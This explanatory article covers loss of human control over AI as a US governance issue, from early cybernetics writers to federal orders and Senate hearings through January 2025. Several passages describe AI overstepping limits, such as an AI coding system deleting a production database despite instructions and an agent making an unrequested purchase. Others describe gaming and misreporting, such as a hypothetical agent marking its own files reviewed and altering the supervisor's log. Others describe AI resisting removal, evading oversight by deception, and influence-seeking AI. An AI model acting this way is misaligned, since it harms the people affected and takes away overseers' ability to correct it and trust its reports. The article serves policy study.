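# Loss of human understanding and control over AI systems as a governance concern in the United States

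## What it means to lose understanding of AI and control over it

Researchers and governments use "loss of control" to describe a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It may last ten minutes in one office or involve a whole society. People are handing AI systems work that used to take human judgment, such as reading case files or writing software, and anyone who hands over enough of that work may lose the ability to tell whether the system does it properly. In the United States, this concern has reached federal policy through rules on explaining automated decisions, requirements that a person stay in charge of certain uses, government tests of the most capable models, and bills that would let officials order a system shut down.

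The term "loss of control" has no settled definition. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date" and thought it covered a "very wide spectrum" of events. Taken literally, it includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails, but many researchers use it to mean something closer to a national disaster.

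### Understanding

In a benefits office, an AI tool might read each application, including payslips and letters, and draft a decision with a few sentences explaining it. A clerk then approves or changes the draft.

She may not know how the model works inside, why it denied this particular applicant, or whether the denial is correct. Learning one of these things does little to help her learn the others. To find out whether the denial is correct, she needs the payslips, the regulations and perhaps twenty minutes, but no knowledge of AI. An engineer who could trace every calculation in the model would still not know whether the applicant had left out a second job.

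It is easy to be misled about why the model produced a denial, because the draft appears to explain it. The reasons in the draft are also output from the model and may not match whatever produced the denial, so a clerk can find them persuasive without learning why the model produced it. People can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, but that may not reflect how the answer arose either.

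When older benefits software denies people wrongly, the agency can have a programmer find the line of code that holds the income limit and read it. A modern AI model has no such line, because no one codes its rules by hand. Developers choose a structure and a training objective, then run very large amounts of data through the model. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") between its many small processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, explains that the model ends up using patterns that training found in the data. Training produces an enormous collection of numbers, with nothing to indicate what each one does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out and explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

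### Control and oversight

In the office, control of an AI system consists of four abilities: setting its goal, observing what it does, correcting it, and stopping it. Any one of these can fail while the other three still work.

Suppose the vendor tuned the tool to reduce overpayments. The clerk sees every draft and can change any of them, and her director could switch the tool off at any time. Even so, the drafts lean towards denial and the agency has lost control of the goal, because nobody there ever decided how to weigh a wrongful denial against a wrongful payment.

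Alternatively, the goal is sound, but the screen shows the clerk only the tool's draft and a confidence score. The tool has misread a scanned payslip. The clerk would correct the mistake if she saw it, but she has eighty files to clear by five o'clock and never opens the scan.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the software misread a payslip and changes the denial to an approval, but the software sends the file back to the queue because her decision conflicts with the model's score. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), human authority is real only if a person's revisions take effect, and a design that blocks them defeats the purpose of having the person there. Her control is also limited, though less severely, if her change goes through but the tool misreads the next payslip in the same way because only the vendor can retrain it.

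An organization may be unable to stop using an AI system even when the off switch works and staff know how to use it. Two years ago the agency let go the people who decided cases by hand, so if the director switches the tool off now, no applicant will receive a payment.

Policy documents tend to group all this under "human oversight", meaning a person's authority and practical ability to monitor, override or halt an AI system. The clerk may well have the authority but not the ability. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) criticizes regulators for using "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably. It defines control as action taken before or while a system runs to prevent a failure, and oversight as reviewing results afterwards or working at the level of policy. By these definitions, the clerk's approve button is a means of control, and an auditor who samples last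 month's files is doing oversight. The difference matters to the applicant because an audit that finds the misread payslips in March comes too late to help with February's rent.

Manheim and Homewood are also wary of the phrase "human in the loop", which describes systems in which a person approves each action before it takes effect. They argue that some of these systems include people only to "check a box" and are not designed to respect the person's judgment. They also argue that oversight depends on understanding, because its basic requirement is the ability to detect failures, which a reviewer cannot do without knowing what a failure looks like.

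### Passive and active loss of control

People can lose control of AI because something prevents them from exercising it, or because they stop trying to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people rely on AI so widely, for decisions or other important functions, that their own control gradually weakens. Drawing on the 2025 edition of that report, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how competition and trust push people to delegate decisions, which then become more complex or opaque until effective intervention is impractical or impossible.

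In the benefits office, this might take a year. The drafts are nearly always right, so the clerk stops opening the attachments. Psychologists call her habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Later, having decided few cases herself, she is slower and less sure when she tries. This is deskilling, the decline of a person's ability after a machine takes over the task.

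Active loss of control occurs when a system itself acts in ways that undermine oversight. Suppose the agency replaces its drafting tool with an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. The agent is told to clear the backlog of unreviewed files, and it marks its own drafts as reviewed or alters the log that the supervisor reads. None of this requires malice or consciousness, since marking a file as reviewed does, in a sense, follow the instruction to clear it.

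Most research labelled "loss of control" is about the active kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active scenarios in its section on the subject and discusses part of the passive kind under human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues leave out passive routes. They graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation in AI systems and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The systems they considered date from mid-2025 or earlier. Evidence about the passive kind has to come from studies of people at work. The remedies differ too. A legal power to shut systems down would help with the agent that alters the log, but not with the clerk, who has no wish to shut anything down.

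### Degrees of loss

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe a situation must be to qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrow definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader one, which covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is broader still and would include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators.

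Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of loss of control in a playbook for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They classify events by severity (how many people suffer harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one real case, an AI coding system deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought an item when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

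**Bounded** loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a scenario the playbook borrows, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI system resists removal and recovery is slow.

**Strict** loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

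The threshold between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an old Department of Homeland Security threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues reached it by reviewing 130 works on the implications of advanced AI, which contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Eight of those were bounded and four were strict. None fell below the threshold, so they infer that a deviation is not loss of control.

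That inference is weaker than the categories themselves. People who write about future catastrophes have little reason to describe a deleted database, so its absence from their scenarios is little evidence of where loss of control begins. The playbook's chart also derives both of its axes from the same dollar estimate, so it cannot distinguish a severe but brief harm from a mild but persistent one. The three labels are still useful, but for American policy it makes more sense to treat a deviation as a small loss of control, since federal rules on human oversight mostly concern ordinary agency uses like the clerk's. Stix and colleagues concede that some deviations may be early warnings, and that loss of control can happen gradually, so its onset may be hard to pinpoint, especially in advance.

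### Control as what people can still do

All of these definitions concern whether someone can restrain the AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with people, defining control as their ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway and then reliably achieve them. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has an excellent harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook.

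On their account, a person or organisation needs four things to be in control: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics; and a system whose parts work toward compatible goals. A failure in any of the four can lead to a loss of control. They cite the Netherlands, where AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud, as an example of the last kind of failure.

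People can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the court loses some of its ability to establish facts, even though no AI system has taken it over or resisted a command. This can happen with AI that falls far short of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in most cognitive fields. The same system can also give some people more control and others less. A benefits office that uses an AI tool to clear its backlog may have gained control, while an applicant who can no longer find anyone to explain a denial has lost some.

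The definition also changes what a remedy has to achieve. If control means being able to restrain an AI system, an agency that can shut its system off has control. Under the newer definition, the agency would have to show that it could still pay benefits next week with the system off.

The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues say that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense "have existed for a long time", and they leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to those who set the goal. The definition would be a poor trigger for a legal duty, because a regulator could find it met almost anywhere. But it seems better than the alternatives as a question for an agency to ask before it lets its experienced clerks go.

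### What federal instruments can require

If the federal government wanted every benefits clerk to have a working override, it could choose among several legal forms for the requirement. The choice would determine who has to comply and how long the requirement is likely to last.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone it covers: agencies, companies, individuals, states | Congress repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |
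| Executive order | The president | Executive-branch agencies | This president or a later one revokes it with a signature; a court or a new statute can also override it |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum | The White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management | The federal agencies it covers | OMB rescinds or replaces it |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance | The Commerce Department's standards agency | Nobody, by its own force | NIST revises or withdraws it |
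| Voluntary agreement | The government and the companies that sign | The signatories, as a matter of reputation | A signatory walks away |

An executive order can direct agencies to give their clerks an override, much as an employer instructs its staff, but it cannot impose the same duty on a private insurer unless an existing statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Most orders also end with a statement that they create no rights enforceable in court, so an applicant could not sue over her clerk's lack of an override. A statute can give her that right. It can also displace state law (preemption), which an executive order generally cannot do without a statute behind it.

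OMB memoranda get less public attention than executive orders, but they give agencies detailed instructions, such as which uses of AI need a human reviewer and by what date. They affect companies indirectly, when an agency writes the requirements into a contract. A memorandum covers a clerk at the Social Security Administration but not one in a state food-assistance office, though Congress can attach conditions to the federal money that the state office spends.

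A regulation stands between a statute and an executive order. It is a binding rule that an agency writes under powers Congress has given it. The agency usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments first, and it must go through the same steps to repeal the rule, so a regulation tends to outlast an executive order.

Even voluntary guidance and company promises can become enforceable. NIST guidance is compulsory for anyone required to follow it by a statute, memorandum or contract. If a company breaks a public promise about its AI systems, the Federal Trade Commission may be able to treat the promise as a deceptive practice, even though the company didn't have to make it.

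## The argument from 1960 to 2025

People feared delegating more to machines than they could supervise decades before today's AI systems existed. Early writers on the subject were thinking of checkers programs and industrial plants, and concern about an economy run largely by AI came later.

### Speed and intelligence

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the popular belief that nothing could come out of a machine that its maker had not put in, and that the maker could therefore always step in and change what it did. He made the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), using the example of a checkers program.

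The program scored possible moves by weighing factors such as the value of the pieces. It periodically reviewed the record of its earlier games and changed the weights to those that best matched winning, much as training adjusts the weights in a modern AI model. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, sometimes with tactics he had not foreseen.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually work out the behaviour of any machine they could build, but he argued that they might not do so before the machine had finished its task, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he cannot feel what position they are in. In another example, a bottle factory runs for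 maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

When speed is the only problem, engineers often add an automatic cutoff, such as a fuse in a circuit. But a cutoff needs a known limit, and nobody in the factory had specified how many bottles were too many. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

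The British statistician I. J. Good (1966, often dated 1965) considered a machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this "ultraintelligent" machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

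As Gizmodo noted, people who quote the passage usually omit that condition. For example, a page of Good's sayings at organism.earth cuts the sentence off just before it. People who quote him also tend to omit his opening line, which says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good wanted the machine built and thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century.

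Good's condition requires more than obedience. The people in his scenario do not know how to control the machine, so they have to ask it and then trust its answer, unless checking the answer is much easier than finding it. Wiener had already doubted that a machine could be both docile and highly capable. He compared the problem to that of a Roman who owned a clever Greek slave, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

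### Dependence and lost skill

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had built the early chatbot ELIZA, was more concerned with the organisations that use computers. His best-known statement of the problem is his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but he had made much of the argument four years earlier in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972). That paper contrasted a program called Mathlab with the software that governments and armies were beginning to rely on. Mathlab did applied mathematics according to explicit theories, so a user who doubted a result could, barring a bug, appeal to the theory. The government systems often had no theory behind them. Teams of programmers had patched them together over many years, and most of those programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use, so nobody understood a whole system.

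As a result, officials made decisions by rules that no one could state. No one could safely change the rules either, because a substantial change to a program that nobody understands will probably break it. Weizenbaum's example was the operating systems on certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could get rid of because too many people depended on them.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book goes further. In a passage that the writer Nicholas Carr quoted on Edge, Weizenbaum wrote that once a computer is thoroughly enmeshed in a structure, no one can take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He rightly called this "virtually a tautology". Someone would have to investigate separately whether an agency has reached that point with a particular system.

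In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who remain in the control room after automation, mainly in industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over manual control requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while one who is out of practice makes it swing above and below the target. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. The process is probably also behaving abnormally then, so controlling it takes more skill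 than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them when the computer has the job because it decides faster and takes more into account.

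She also argued that the problem takes time to appear. The first supervisors of an automated plant used to run it by hand, and the plant is "riding on their skills". Later operators will not have those skills, so an organisation can automate, find that supervision works well, and wrongly conclude that it will continue to.

Bainbridge thought the decline was avoidable. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. If they had to follow the computer's decisions in detail, designers could make it decide at a pace and by methods that a person could follow, even if that made it less efficient. If a plant could fail within seconds, with unacceptable consequences, and nobody could build a reliable automatic response, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on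 training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

### From the control room to society

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, described two ways a whole society could end up in a similar position. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

The first starts with measurement. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, but much less well for the goal they actually have, which is less crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. A police force that uses it to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security may eventually achieve both by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

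Christiano expected that people would at first notice and repair flaws in the measures. As the systems became more complex, the repairs would become too hard for human reasoning, so people would hand those over as well and judge them by another measure. People would in fact get richer for a while, and there might be no point at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

The second route is active loss of control. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence. They would behave well while that was the best way to gain it, and stop once society had become too dependent on automation to recover from many systems failing together. Control might also be lost without any visible disaster. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that the automated institution beneath them ignored it. Christiano worried that if people dealt promptly with small failures, they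 might never experience the medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act.

The post contains no data, and Christiano calls any precise vision of catastrophe highly unlikely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* says the first route assumes that machine learning favours easily measured goals much more strongly than human institutions already do. Its author was not persuaded that the scenario was likely enough to worry about. Christiano conceded that in the short run the scenario would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely scenarios involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

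In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose their influence without a sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaced human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in its profile of the problem, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, that this could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against people.

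Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, explains that institutions have also needed people in order to function, which has helped keep institutions in line with what people want. In the benefits office, a clerk ordered to deny valid claims can refuse, leak the order or resign. If enough clerks do so, the agency cannot carry out the policy. If the agency uses an AI tool to deny the claims, it does not need the clerks' cooperation. Citizens can still vote against the policy, but they have lost the check that the clerks provided, which nobody had needed to write into law.

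### The argument in premises

Together these texts support an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Delegating work to AI systems saves time or money, so the practice spreads, and organisations that abstain risk falling behind.
2. People who delegate a task lose practice at it, and they lose the information they used to pick up while doing it.
3. They cannot make up for this by reading the model's weights.
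4. The systems produce more output than people can review.
5. As the staff, skills and procedures of the old way disappear, going back becomes expensive.
6. People therefore lose control without anyone having decided to give it up.

The five premises are empirical and could be true in one workplace and false in another. Adoption and cost figures help test the first. Bainbridge gave reasons to believe the second for industrial plants, but testing it for AI requires experiments on the skills of people who use AI at work and how well they review its output. The third describes today's models and could become false if interpretability research succeeds. An agency could test the fifth by switching a system off for a day and seeing what still works.

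The fourth premise is less damaging than it looks, because the office can keep track of the tool's general behaviour by checking a random sample of drafts. If the clerk needs twenty minutes to check a draft properly, she can check 24 of the eighty in an eight-hour day. If four of the eighty are wrong, she has about a 77% chance of finding at least one of them that day, and after a week at that rate she will almost certainly know that the tool makes mistakes. Sampling cannot protect each applicant, though, because if only one draft is wrong, she has a 30% chance of finding it that day, and the applicant will probably go without the money. Sampling also works only if the clerk can still recognise a wrong decision, which the second premise puts in doubt.

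The last step of the argument is the weakest. The premises show that control becomes expensive to keep, but people pay for expensive things they value enough, as airlines do with flight simulators. The conclusion follows only if the people who would have to pay for oversight think it isn't worth the cost, or notice too late that they have lost control.

The step, already weak for a single organisation, is much weaker for a whole society. When one benefits office loses control of its tool, an auditor, a court or a legislature can step in. A society loses control only if those bodies lose their own abilities at around the same time. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since AI can replace human work in all of them, but they do not show that it will happen. Chin and colleagues make the related complaint that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems would lead people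 to lose their influence over the world, without always making clear how.

### Objections and replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change society slowly enough for ordinary controls to keep up. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it with electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile, people would develop controls such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and limits on what a system can access, and a growing share of human work would be supervising AI. Companies would have their own reason to pay for this oversight, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes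 to be worth using.

If they are right about the pace, people have more time to notice a problem, and the conclusion becomes much less likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects more narrowly that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption would also give institutions time to adapt.

But slow change does not preserve skill. If automation takes twenty years, the people who knew how to do the work by hand may have retired before anyone needs them. Supervising AI is also the kind of job Bainbridge warned about, and it will work only if designers and employers adopt remedies like hers. Slow adoption by customers offers little protection from what happens inside AI companies, where the agent incidents of 2026 began. The market argument works best when a company suffers from its own mistakes, but a wrongful denial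 in the benefits office hurts the applicant and saves the agency money.

Another objection is that people have always depended on experts and machines they do not understand. Passengers cannot check a pilot's decisions, and doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Chin and colleagues cite a writer who argues that people never controlled technology and so cannot lose control of it.

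The aspirin example weakens the third premise because it shows that testing can sometimes replace understanding. Testing works for aspirin because the next pill is the same as the ones in the trial. An AI model needs continued testing because its vendor may update it every few months, and a benefits office may start using it on cases that nobody tested.

A passenger does not know how to fly, but other pilots do, and they can investigate a crash or fail a bad trainee. An organisation that delegates work to AI, however, may eventually have no one with the skill to do that work, and if its competitors do the same, it cannot hire anyone either. Weizenbaum saw a further difference in who is responsible for a decision. When his father appealed to what "is written", he could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's computer systems had no author in that sense, so nobody was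 responsible for their output. People can reasonably rely on things they do not understand, but that does not answer the second premise's concern about the loss of skill.

Users and firms can also stop using a system that serves them badly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators, who disliked the automation, otherwise switched the process to manual.

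They could do so because they still knew how to run the plant. They also knew what they were withdrawing from, unlike the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who learned of his problem six months too late. A firm that replaces one AI vendor with another stops using a product but does not recover the ability to do the work itself. The person who suffers may also have no say, as with an applicant who cannot take her claim anywhere but the Social Security Administration.

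On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an extreme version, in which AI systems do almost everything in the world and do not want people to reverse the change. That goes well beyond the fifth premise, which requires only that reversal be difficult or expensive. The objection seems right for ordinary consumer products, since people can stop using an app, but it is much weaker for a public service that has dismantled its manual process.

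Critics also say that warnings about loss of control distract from the harm AI already does and the power of the companies that build it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider problems such as inequality and concentrated power more pressing than an AI catastrophe, and they fear that drastic restrictions on who may build AI would concentrate power further. Weizenbaum raised a similar concern about exaggeration in 1972. He thought most of the harm computers could do came from the properties people attributed to them, and he urged his colleagues to be modest in their claims. A company that warns its product may soon escape human control is also telling customers how capable the product is.

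This objection is stronger against predictions of superintelligence than against the passive kind of loss, because a wrongful denial that no one in the office can detect is both a present harm and a loss of control. But the critics have a point that the argument can make it sound as if nobody is responsible, since it concludes that people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Weizenbaum rejected this fatalism, even though he had just described systems that nobody could change. He said that people who call such systems inevitable "surrender" their humanity, and that individual computer scientists can and must decide what to build. In the benefits office, nobody decided to lose control of the tool, but the director did decide to let the experienced clerks go, and a rule could have required her to keep some of them.

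## Federal rules on explanation and human oversight, 2016 to January 2025

Federal officials first focused on the problem of people having to decide whether to rely on a machine-learning model's answer when they cannot tell why the model gave it. By 2023, officials were also asking companies whether their models could copy themselves or deceive the people supervising them.

### Explaining single decisions

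The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, opened its explainable AI programme in 2016. The programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to prospective researchers that August in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). DARPA's call for proposals, which had the same title, asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that makes people trust a wrong answer does harm. Gunning's progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), listed questions that users should be able to get answered, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

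Research teams began work in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes their work as building models that were easier to explain, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying what makes an explanation effective for the reader.

One technique explains a model's decisions without examining its internal workings. In a benefits office, software would change one fact in an application at a time, such as raising the applicant's income by $50, and record whether the draft decision changed. From many such trials it would build a simpler model that a clerk could read and that gives similar answers for similar applicants. Because the simpler model only imitates the original, it can give the wrong reason for a denial. Other teams built models that people could read from the start, or trained neural networks to produce reasons along with their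 answers.

The programme ended in 2021 with mixed results. Users preferred systems that provided explanations, and the explanations helped most when the system was wrong. But reading them could take so much effort that users did worse at the task, a serious drawback for staff with many files to process.

DARPA funded research but imposed no duty to explain. The strongest federal duty to explain came from consumer law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in the 1970s, entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that this duty still applied when their algorithm was too complex for them to understand, so they could not lawfully use an algorithm to refuse credit if they could not give the reasons.

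### An off switch for agencies

In late 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. It gave civilian agencies nine principles for using AI. One required agencies to make the operations and outcomes of their AI "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate".

The order's wording gave agencies broad discretion. An engineer, a clerk and a denied applicant need different kinds of understanding, and the order did not define what was sufficient for any of them. A benefits agency could have claimed to comply by publishing a plain description of its tool, which would not tell an applicant why the tool had recommended a denial.

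The order was more concrete about stopping a system. Agencies were supposed to keep a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that performed inconsistently with its intended use or with the order. They also had to list their uses of AI every year. If they found one that broke the principles, they had 120 days to write a plan to fix or retire it, and were to try to carry out the plan within another 180 days. Trump exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Like most executive orders, the order gave the public no right to sue.

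Congress instructed NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidance for organisations of every kind. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) distinguishes transparency, which can show what happened in a system, from explainability, which can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability, which can show why it made the decision and what the output means to the user. Most AI researchers use "interpretability" differently, for the study of a model's internal workings.

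Under MANAGE 2.4, the framework's provision on stopping AI, organisations should have working mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any AI system whose behaviour or results are "inconsistent with intended use". The three verbs come from Trump's order. NIST describes the framework as voluntary, so a company may ignore the provision or stop following it after adopting it.

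Even an organisation that follows MANAGE 2.4 has to notice bad performance before it can act, which was Wiener's point about the off switch. NIST helps with this elsewhere in the framework by recommending that organisations monitor systems after deployment, let people appeal and override their output, and consider "viable non-AI alternative systems". If the benefits agency followed that last recommendation, it might still be able to pay people with the tool switched off. NIST has since posted a notice above its online copy of *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's first chapter, that a revision is in progress.

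### The Senate hears about systems that escape

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. As an example of a safety test, he suggested checking whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

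Christina Montgomery of IBM argued at the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with stricter rules for riskier uses. This disagreement recurs throughout later policy. Regulating uses works well for the benefits office, where the harm comes from a decision about a particular applicant, but less well for a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use.

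In July the subcommittee heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Bengio warned that within a few years or a couple of decades, people might lose control of AI systems smarter than themselves. He thought the danger depended on who had access to a system, how well its goals matched people's intentions, how capable it was, and what it could do in the world. Russell called for a mandatory kill switch that would operate if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. Amodei put more emphasis on misuse, and warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

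The witnesses offered forecasts and proposals, with little evidence from working systems. But they put active loss of control into the Senate record, along with a licensing scheme and a kill switch as possible remedies. Four days before the July hearing, seven companies had made a voluntary promise to the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities, including self-replication.

### Executive Order 14110

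President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covered many subjects, including civil rights and immigration. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

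Biden gave three examples of such tasks. Two concerned misuse: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous ability.

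The third example does not specify who would be evading control. It seems to cover a model that hides its actions from its own developer, but it might also cover one that helps a person hide from a regulator. The clause was part of a definition, and a company whose model met that definition had to report to the government but could still train, sell and use the model.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the general threshold was roughly five times that amount.

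Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The order applied to clusters housed in one data centre, linked by fast connections, and theoretically capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve well under half of the theoretical maximum, so about a month is more realistic.

Developers can calculate a model's training computation before training starts, and the government can check it, which makes it a practical basis for a reporting threshold. Nobody had a reliable test for how well a model could deceive its supervisors. But training computation is only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering, which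 the threshold did not count. Developers would have had to report a very large harmless model but not a smaller one that was good at evading oversight. The threshold seems acceptable for deciding which developers to question first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which models are safe.

Biden relied for authority over private companies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Critics in industry and Congress thought that using the law for continuing supervision of software developers stretched it too far. The administration could reasonably reply that the Commerce Department had long used the act to survey defence industries, and that his order required companies to provide information but gave no one the power to forbid a model.

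Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the finished model's weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, the reports had to include results on several specific dangers, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

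That last requirement covered only results from relevant testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. The interim list also left out evading human oversight, although the order's definition included it.

The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require reports from companies. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to notify it every quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planning one within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions. Owners of sufficiently large computing clusters would also have to report. The department thought no more than about fifteen companies had passed the thresholds. It took public comments until October but did not finalise the rule before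 Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Within hours, Trump revoked the order that had instructed the department to require the reports.

### The AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order and during an international AI safety summit in Britain. The institute, part of NIST, was to develop tests for advanced models and guidance for the companies making them. The order had not named it and no statute established it, although Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in 2024.

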